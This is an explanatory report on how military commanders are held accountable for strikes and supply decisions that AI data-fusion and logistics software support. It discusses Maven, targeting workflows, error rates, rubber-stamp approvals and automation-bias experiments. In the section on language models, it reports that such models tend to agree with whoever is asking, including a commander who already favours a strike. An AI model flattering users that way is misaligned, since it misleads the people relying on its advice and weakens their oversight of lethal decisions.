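# Accountability of Military Commanders for Decisions Supported by AI Data Fusion and Autonomous Logistics

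## What does it mean to hold a commander accountable?

The accountability of military commanders for AI-supported decisions is a question of military law, ethics and organisation. It concerns who must explain a strike or a supply failure that software helped to produce, to whom, and with what consequences. The question arises most often with two kinds of software, data fusion and autonomous logistics. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate of what is where. A fusion program might combine drone video, an intercepted radio signal and an old entry in a buildings database into a single marker on a map. The US military's Maven Smart System does this on a large scale. Autonomous logistics is supply, maintenance and transport in which software forecasts, allocates or moves goods without a person deciding each step. Examples range from a program that orders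 a spare part before the old one fails to a driverless truck.

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander approves two proposals on her screen at four in the morning. One is a strike on a building that the fusion software marks as an enemy communications post. The other is a resupply plan that sends the brigade's unmanned trucks to two battalions and delays a delivery of blood to a third, which is forecast to have a quiet day. The building has in fact housed a clinic for a year, and the strike kills nineteen people inside. The third battalion is attacked before noon, and two of its wounded die because the blood has run out.

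The colonel has to answer for both outcomes, whether or not she did anything wrong. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, so an inquiry that clears the colonel has still held her to account. Publishing information, such as a press release about the clinic, is not enough by itself because it does not put her before anyone who can question her and act on the answer.

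Moral blame is a separate matter and depends on what she knew and could have found out. She may deserve little blame for the clinic if nothing on the screen showed how old the database entry was, and much more for the blood if a logistics officer had warned her that the forecast was unreliable.

Legal liability requires an offence and proof of each of its elements. Most war crimes require intent, as *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) points out, and the colonel intended to hit a communications post. Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but there may be no such crime here. The deaths of the two soldiers probably raise no war-crimes question, since that body of law mostly protects civilians and the enemy's captured and wounded.

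A commander's state can be responsible even if she is not guilty of any crime, because states are responsible for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their forces, including violations that are not crimes. This responsibility is hard to enforce. Dickinson notes that the International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction and that only states can bring cases there, which they are often reluctant to do.

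### Who can make a commander answer

Public officials usually face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A US commander faces these:

| Forum | Who decides | Proof needed | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-martial | A military judge or a panel of service members | Beyond reasonable doubt | Confinement, loss of pay, punitive discharge |
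| Nonjudicial punishment | A superior commander, without a trial | Varies by service | Reprimand, restriction, loss of some pay |
| Administrative investigation | An appointed officer finds the facts; a superior acts on them | More likely than not | Reprimand, relief from command, separation from the service |
| Legislature | Elected members | No fixed standard | Hearings, public criticism, pressure on ministers, new law or budget limits |

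The Manual for Courts-Martial (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) also lists courts of inquiry, which investigate any matter that a competent authority refers to them.

Dereliction of duty is the offence that best fits the colonel's case. In the U.S. Department of Defense's wording, prosecutors must show that she had certain duties, that she "knew or reasonably should have known" of them, and that she was derelict, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. This knowledge requirement applies only to her duties, so she need not have known about the clinic. If her job included checking how old the target information was, and she carelessly skipped the check, a court could convict her. The offence also covers the resupply plan, which the law of war hardly regulates.

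The penalties for dereliction of duty are modest next to those for war crimes. Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a defence law firm's guide to that article of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, gives a maximum of three months' confinement and no punitive discharge for negligent dereliction. If the neglect caused death or grievous bodily harm, the maximum is eighteen months and a bad-conduct discharge. For wilful dereliction that causes death, another firm's *UCMJ Article 92* gives two years and a dishonourable discharge.

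People have long disputed whether ordinary carelessness in combat should be a crime. In *36 M.J. 415* (1993), an officer convicted of dereliction argued before the United States Court of Military Appeals that simple negligence was an unfair test for the tactical decisions of line officers. The objection has some force, because commanders decide with bad information and little time, and hindsight makes most errors look careless. But negligent dereliction remains an offence, and in 2018 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed in *United States v. Blanks* that military law has recognised it since the Uniform Code of Military Justice began.

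Most commanders who answer for a mistaken strike do so in an administrative inquiry. The U.S. Army calls its version an AR 15-6 investigation, after the regulation that governs it. The chain of command convenes it, and Honest MOS, an unofficial guide for soldiers, puts the proof required at 51 per cent. The inquiry cannot send anyone to prison, but its evidence can be used in a parallel criminal investigation. *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) makes clear that the "subject" of an investigation need not be suspected of a crime, since failing in some duty or requirement is enough for adverse administrative action. Canada separates administrative and criminal investigations more sharply. According to Dickinson, a Canadian board of inquiry that uncovers evidence of a crime must stop and pass the matter to criminal investigators.

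The investigation of the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows what such an inquiry can do. The attack killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and 4 caretakers. General John Campbell, the commander of US forces in the country, appointed another general to investigate. Dickinson summarises the findings. The aircraft took off early, before its crew had the no-strike list, and its video feed failed. Senior officers had both the list and the building's coordinates, but approved the target without noticing that the coordinates were on the list. The investigation concluded that some personnel had broken the law of war but had not committed war crimes, a conclusion that human rights organisations disputed. Nobody stood trial, but sixteen service members, one of them a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures ranging from retraining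 to removal from command. The Secretary of Defense also ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems, which a criminal court could not have done.

Dickinson thinks scholars have underrated this kind of accountability, and the Kunduz case supports her view. It also illustrates a limitation she concedes: this accountability depends entirely on the willingness of officials inside the organisation. She reports that after friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003, US Central Command's investigator found no criminal, negligent or reckless conduct and recommended no discipline. A separate group of experts then examined the system's failures. Lawyers disagree about whether an inquiry inside the chain of command is independent enough. Some think it is, as long as nobody interferes with it, while others want certain cases sent outside the chain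 of command.

A legislature is outside the chain of command, but it can judge only what it is shown. On 28 February 2026 two US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Most of what the public has since learned about the investigation comes from anonymous officials. One of them told Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the findings reached Central Command in April. In July members of Congress were still asking for them, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported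 in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, and in September the Pentagon had still not released a report. United Nations investigators found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, but that standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the investigators cannot punish anyone.

### The people around the commander

Several people handle a proposal before it reaches the colonel. Intelligence staff collect and interpret reports and keep the file on each site current, so they should know when anybody last looked at the building. Targeting staff turn a site into a proposed target by choosing the weapon and aim point, estimating the civilian harm and checking the location against the no-strike list. The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US forces, says whether the strike would be lawful on the facts presented.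 The adviser does not normally check those facts independently, and the commander makes the decision.

Logistics staff track stocks, set priorities and decide how far to trust a forecast. The operator who runs the software may see a confidence score or a warning that never reaches the colonel's briefing. The contractor who built the program, and who may have updated it last week, probably knows the most about how it fails, but contractors work outside the chain of command and the colonel may never speak to one.

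A commander may have little contact with the people whose work informs a strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a scenario in which a commander receives a target recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell whose members the commander has never met has spent sixteen hours building the file. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty seconds for the legal officer to advise. The article criticises published Australian doctrine for not yet specifying what standard applies to that commander.

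Bovens calls the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands, in which an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. Armed forces usually solve it by hierarchy. The person at the top answers to the outside world, then calls the people below to account. This is quick and gives the public a named person to hold responsible, but it can put all the blame on someone who made a small part of the mistake. Judging each person by their own contribution, as a criminal court must, is fairer but requires evidence of what each person saw and passed on. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026) reports a similar argument from Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He argues that the law still applies when AI is involved, but that investigators struggle to use it when the relevant conduct is spread across programmers, purchasing officials, analysts,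 operators and vendors.

In the colonel's case, suppose an analyst had marked the building "last checked fourteen months ago" but the fusion software left that note off the summary screen. The analyst did the job properly, and the colonel never saw the note. The fault then lies with whoever designed the screen or whoever accepted it for use, and a hierarchical inquiry might never reach them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

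Much of the writing on accountability and military AI concerns autonomous weapons, and only part of it applies to data fusion and logistics. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Dickinson quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A decision support system is software that only informs or recommends while a person formally decides, and armed forces use such systems for logistics and recruitment as well as for intelligence and targeting, as *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes. Both programs on the colonel's screen are decision support systems. Her unmanned trucks act by themselves, but they are not weapons.

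With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be to switch it on, hours before it finds a target nobody had in mind. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) uses "accountability gap" for the difficulty prosecutors then have in attributing a war crime to people who had little or no control over the weapon. With decision support, somebody has always approved the specific target at the specific time, but how much that person understood remains uncertain.

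The boundary of autonomy is less firm than the definitions suggest. Legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Dickinson cites, treat autonomy as a continuum and argue that a system becomes autonomous in practice once the human role is "vanishingly small". A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds is getting close to that point, however the software is officially classified.

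### The official position, and the doubt about it

Officially, using AI does not change who is responsible. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for whether an AI tool is used lawfully. Hegseth has told the Senate much the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is far more wary of these tools, agrees. In its observations on the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, it holds that people must make the legal judgements in an attack, that they and their commanders are responsible for those judgements, and that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine.

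The rule is useful because a commander who could blame the program would have less reason to question it, and because no forum can discipline a program. But naming a responsible person may achieve little when that person had no means of checking the advice. The ICRC warns that a complex system can merge many steps, each of which once involved a person, into one output. The commander can then only accept or reject the whole, even if she is willing to examine it. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, adds that people under pressure tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, so a human who is formally "in the loop" may exercise no real oversight.

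If that describes the colonel, a forum has two bad options. It can punish her for an error she could not have seen, which is unfair and mostly teaches other commanders to avoid the job. Or it can accept that she acted reasonably and not punish her, in which case nobody may be held accountable for the clinic, because the analyst and the legal adviser acted reasonably too.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, disputes the premise. It argues that human decisions under stress were always opaque, and that software can at least record what information a commander had and which options she rejected. This is a good point about evidence, because a stored record would settle whether the analyst's note reached her screen, while memory might not. But the record would not have given her the time or the means to check the building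 before she approved the strike.

Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Lyngaas interviewed, says investigators of a strike like Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. For the colonel, that depends on how many proposals were waiting at four in the morning, whether she could open the file behind the marker, and what anyone had told her about how often the software was wrong. She may not have controlled these things, because her superiors and the officials who bought the system made some of those choices.

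## What do data-fusion tools do, and which decisions do they change?

The marker on the colonel's screen comes at the end of a long series of steps. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion, targeting and planning platform that the software company Palantir built and that the US military and NATO use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with the narrow aim of using software to find objects in drone video, because there was far more footage than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description of how the system works. It relies partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it may show the system at its best.

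### From raw feeds to a marker on the map

Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. At V Corps, an Army headquarters that works with NATO in Europe, the inputs include social media posts (Blanco, 2026, *The Brain of the Battlefield*). Many of these sources use their own data formats, and analysts used to piece them together by hand, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says this took 97 per cent of their time and left 3 per cent for analysis.

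The software therefore converts everything into a shared data model, often called an ontology. The model consists of objects, such as a building, a vehicle or a military unit, and each object has properties and links to other objects. Programs called pipelines import data from each source and fill in the properties. In the colonel's case, the old database entry would become a building with a location, a category ("communications post") and perhaps a date. The drone video and the radio signal would link to that building.

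Whoever designs the model decides what information it can hold. If it has no property for the date of the last check, the analyst's note on the colonel's building may never reach the map. Major Jeffrey Wilson, who does data analysis at V Corps, told Blanco that these tools need inputs, parameters and definitions that match how the unit works, and that without them the results can be inconsistent or unusable. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who helped to design Maven, similarly told War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, that the algorithms are only usable if somebody governs the data well.

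Computer-vision models then search the images for objects. Developers train these models on pictures in which people have labelled the objects, until the models can match patterns of pixels to labels. For each likely object in a new image, a model produces a label and a score. These systems display only the objects that score above a set threshold. Maven shows each one in a yellow box, and an analyst can accept or reject the label.

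People can misinterpret an object that software has labelled correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what its presence meant.

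### How often the detections are right

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. According to The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's rate dropped to 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* notes that the training data leaned heavily towards deserts, which probably explains the drop.

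Developers can sometimes fix that sort of weakness quickly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans helping Ukraine had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on images of Russian tanks. (Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book on Project Maven is the source of much public knowledge about it.) So the 2024 figures may badly understate what Maven can do now. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, aims to match or beat human performance, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has begun accrediting models for accuracy and reliability. But there seem to be no newer public figures, and outsiders cannot tell how close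 the agency is to its goal.

Even a current figure of this kind would be incomplete, because a commander needs to know both the share of real tanks that the software finds and the share of its alerts that turn out to be tanks. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent a week into Maven's first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These reports could both be true of the same software if the 80 per cent refers to the share of real objects it found.

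Suppose that software searches a region with 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military and the rest civilian. It detects 90 per cent of the military sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 90 military sites and 495 civilian ones, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged sites are military. Most are civilian, despite the low false-alarm rate, because the region has 99 times as many civilian sites as military ones.

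Raising the alert threshold helps at a price. The second row of this table assumes a stricter setting that finds 60 per cent of the military sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| Setting | Military sites flagged | Civilian sites flagged | Share of flags that are military | Military sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 10 |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 99 | 37.7% | 40 |

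Analysts would check the flags before anyone fired. Twenty analysts dividing up the 585 flags, at ten minutes per flag, would need almost five hours. Even if they kept every military site and removed nine in ten of the civilian ones, about 50 civilian sites would remain, more than a third of the list.

Armed forces usually choose where to search, and that choice strongly affects how often a detector is right. Manson reports an argument that more risk from algorithms is acceptable at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. The arithmetic supports this if the ships do leave. If half of the 10,000 objects were enemy vessels, the detector with the lower threshold would be right about 95 per cent of the time. A commander who has seen it perform well at sea could easily trust it too much over a town.

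### When two reports are really one

After detection, the software has to work out which reports concern the same object. It can compare their location, time and type, then merge them or keep them separate. Palantir and the Pentagon have published little about how Maven does this. Combining reports can have large benefits. In Afghanistan, an earlier Palantir platform brought together records from different sources and showed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times, as Kraus recounts. But software can also count one truck as two or treat neighbouring buildings as one site. The school in Minab stood inside the perimeter of a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

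A less visible error arises when reports agree only because they share a source. Suppose a site has a 10 per cent chance of being military before any reports come in, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a report arrives that is five times as likely if the site is military as if it is civilian. This multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, or a 35.7 per cent chance. A second report of the same strength, if independent, multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 9, or 73.5 per cent.

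If the second report copies the first, the chance stays at 35.7 per cent. Software that counted both reports would show the site as probably military when it is probably civilian. A third report copied from the first would raise the displayed figure to 93.3 per cent, close to the 0.94 on the commander's screen in the scenario from The Cove, even though all three reports would rest on a single observation.

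Copies arise in ordinary work, as when one agency writes up an intercepted call, a second quotes the write-up, and an officer puts both in a summary. Many other reports are only partly independent, such as two analysts' readings of the same blurred video, and the correct figure then lies between 35.7 and 73.5 per cent. To find it, the software needs a record of where each report came from. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* describes one practice that helps, the NGA's standard label for intelligence products that no person has worked on. An analyst who sees the label at least knows that a matching report from the same software is weak confirmation.

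### From a marker to a strike

Once an analyst accepts a marker, it becomes a candidate target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the steps soldiers practised with Maven. They identified and located possible targets, filtered out unlawful ones, prioritised the rest, assigned them to units and fired. Maven passes requests for approval up the chain of command and later stores the damage assessments.

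It also ranks the means of attack. CSIS explains that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result. The same screen can show friendly forces and the civilian population. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, that included an early version of the whole sequence. The software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

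Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That process was slow and introduced mistakes, but it also meant that several people handled each target separately, and any of them might have noticed if it was a clinic. Whether a single platform keeps those chances to catch an error depends on how many separate checks its designers build into the workflow.

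### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. They speed up the work around targets, much of which involves text, but according to Manson they do not find targets in images. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports a Pentagon claim that Maven helps process about 6 million pages a day. A user can ask questions about documents in plain language, build a small assistant for a particular task or ask for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of image detections and look for patterns over time.

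An anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the number of targets Maven could process in a day rose from 1,000 to 5,000. Both accounts come from Manson, so they are probably one piece of evidence.

The new errors are harder to spot than a box around the wrong object. A fluent summary can omit a crucial caveat, or reword two reports so that their common source is no longer apparent. Manson adds that the models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is a problem when a commander already favours a strike. The model can also be replaced, and what a staff has learned about one model's mistakes may not apply well to the next. Anthropic's Claude was the first to do this work in Maven, but after a contract dispute in 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove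 it, and Anthropic went to court.

### How far Maven has spread

Maven had 20,000 users in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All six US armed services and every combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as space) use it. The whole Marine Corps, including its reserves, has had access since October 2026. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to supply and readiness data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

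NATO's version of the Maven Smart System became fully operational on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that NATO keeps the data on its own servers and that the system can use models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Training still lags behind deployment. In March 2026 the US Army was preparing an eight-hour course for operators, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Operators can learn the interface in that time, but probably not when to distrust the system's output.

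Ukraine's Delta system does a similar job, but volunteers and soldiers developed it from the bottom up as a shared map. The government formally approved it for military use in February 2023. It runs on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones, and combines drone video and satellite images with reports from troops and civilians. Small units can therefore see and add to much the same picture as their headquarters, which gives them more information and moves some decisions down to them. Copied reports are still a problem, because ten reports of one column of tanks could come from ten witnesses, or from one witness and nine people who read his message.

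### Gains in speed and awareness

The most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco's study of its early use by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell used in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The result is striking, but it comes from exercises with practice targets and from interviews with people who had built or used the system. It concerns efficiency, which was also how the corps commander judged the project, so we cannot tell from it whether the smaller cell would catch as many mistaken targets as the larger one.

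The wartime figures also don't measure how many targets were what the files described. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley's figure is 13,000 targets in 38 days.

There is also some evidence that these tools improve awareness. During one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In 2022 the system helped XVIII Airborne Corps send Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. One member of the Maven team claimed that wider use of AI would have prevented the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. It might have, if the model had identified the people at the scene as civilians, but nobody can test that now.

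Shabibi looked for evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found none. US strikes and civilian deaths rose instead. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because changes in US policy also contributed, as Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes. Faster targeting could also increase total harm even if each strike became more accurate, because there would be more strikes.

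### Which decisions move

Data-fusion tools bring some choices closer to the commander. Before Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images. Now they can search them directly. Users can also choose which algorithms to run, and they can compare weapons in seconds. A corps headquarters can therefore do much of the work it once had to request from elsewhere, so it is fair to hold its commander accountable for more of that work.

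Other choices move away from the commander, often to people who may not think of themselves as making military decisions. The alert threshold is the clearest example. In the table above, the lower setting wrongly flags 396 more civilian sites than the higher one but misses 30 fewer military sites. A commander whose own troops are under fire might want the lower setting, and one planning strikes near a city might want the higher. If a developer picks the setting months earlier, or a technician leaves it at the default, the commander has not made that choice and may not know it existed.

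Somebody also decides which data feeds to connect, how often to refresh them and which to prefer when they disagree. If the no-strike list updates weekly and the enemy-sites database updates hourly, a new clinic can be missing from the map for days while new targets appear within an hour. The commander sees one map, with no sign that some of its data is older than the rest. Maven also tailors the display to each user's role and clearance, which protects secrets but means a commander and her analyst may see different versions of the map.

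Ranking criteria reflect judgements about what matters. A list that sorts weapons by time to strike puts the fastest first, even though a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb might avoid damaging the house next door. Public demonstrations may not show every criterion, and Maven's rankings may well include civilian risk. A commander should still know whether they do, because people in a hurry will often choose the first item on a list.

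Data-fusion tools also affect decisions by leaving out sites and options. In the example, ten military sites fall below the lower threshold, so nobody reviews them. A screen that offers three ways to strike may have no button for sending another drone or waiting until morning. The colonel can still order either, but at 4 a.m. she has to think of it herself.

Lower-level commanders may lose more control over the pace of decisions than over any other choice, because senior commanders set it for everyone below them. Army leaders told Probasco that they hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting targets rejected as well as chosen. In a cell of 20 people making all of these decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, and one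 officer told her how he quickly approved the algorithm's findings one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the targets may have been easy to identify.

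## Is a human approval of an AI recommendation a real judgement?

An officer who accepts three AI recommendations in a row may have checked all or none of them, and the approvals may look identical afterwards. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also says that AI can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true even if the person approving a strike could not have found a good reason to reject it.

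To make a real judgement, the person approving an AI recommendation needs time to check it, some information that does not come from the system, and the freedom to refuse. An approval without these may still be correct, because the system may be right, but the person adds little to it.

Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, made a similar argument on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass laws. She said that an "approval button" does not give people control if they lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's witness list, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, also names Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, a think-tank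 scholar and an ethicist, but nobody from the Pentagon or from a company that builds these systems, so the people who know most about how approvals work in practice did not testify.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to require that approvers have enough time and information for genuine judgement. The letter assumes that an armed force could provide both.

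### Time to check

An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence journal, divides 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes of the Iran war's first day and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes one person working without sleep makes every decision in turn, but a headquarters can share the work. Spending one officer-hour on each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 officers on duty throughout the day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

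The first day was also unusually busy. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets over the 38-day war, an average of about 342 a day.

| Review time per target | Officers on duty for 1,000 targets a day | Officers on duty for 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 7 | about 2 |
| 1 hour | about 42 | about 14 |
| 4 hours | about 167 | about 57 |

These are small numbers for a force whose targeting cell in 2003 had more than 2,000 staff, so a shortage of review time is largely a staffing choice. But the main selling point of the new software is that a cell of 20 can do the old cell's work. If all 20 worked around the clock and only reviewed targets, they could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day.

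Officers are not interchangeable, although the arithmetic treats them as if they were. Reviewing a target may require someone who can read radar images and someone who knows the law, and the final approval usually belongs to one of a few commanders. A commander who personally approves 100 strikes in a 12-hour shift has about seven minutes for each, however many people worked on the files.

Armed forces also prepare many targets long before a war, so an approval on the first day may be the last step of a review that took months. The commander then mainly needs to know whether anything has changed since the target was prepared. That check may take only ten minutes if someone has a recent image, but skipping it would waste much of the earlier care.

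Extra staff cannot help when the target is about to move. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Simpson imagines a ship's defensive gun that must hit 1,000 incoming threats within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to permit firing. The operator formally controls every shot but does not judge any of them. Simpson calls this exploitative because the armed force could blame her for a mistake she had no time to prevent.

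The most disputed claims about review time concern Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, describes the practice as "a few seconds of rubber-stamping". The Israeli military replied at the time that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military did not use AI to identify militants, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

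Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the claim that approvals took only seconds is "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. Approvals could still have been quick, since a headquarters can accept a low confidence level and also check each name briefly. If commanders did choose the level, they made a real judgement about how many mistakes to tolerate across thousands of names, but that cannot replace a judgement about any one person.

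### Information from outside the system

Time does little good if the reviewer spends it rereading the software's output. The colonel in the opening example could have studied her screen for an hour and still seen a communications post. A two-minute call to someone who had recently driven past the building might have saved the clinic. A new image would also help, as would the opinion of an analyst who had not yet seen the software's label.

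None of this would reveal the options that the software had left out, a problem that War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap".

Few experiments with military participants have tested what people do when they can see for themselves that the advice is wrong. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, after inviting 529 from a compulsory course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. Each participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features partly or fully hidden.

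In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment with the same task, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and Kahn and colleagues used the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the full sample, a little familiarity with AI seemed to make people overconfident in it, and the effect faded as their knowledge and experience grew. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

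The paper counts a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and includes only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the right answer. Cadets made such a switch in 3.9 per cent of rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. The paper's statistical model covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It predicts that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

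The cadets did much better, though the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect military education but say they cannot prove it, and AI background did not predict the errors once the model controlled for the other factors. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have a decent reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

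Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested as when they were told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. If officers respond as the cadets did, briefing commanders on how reliable a system is should change what they do with its advice.

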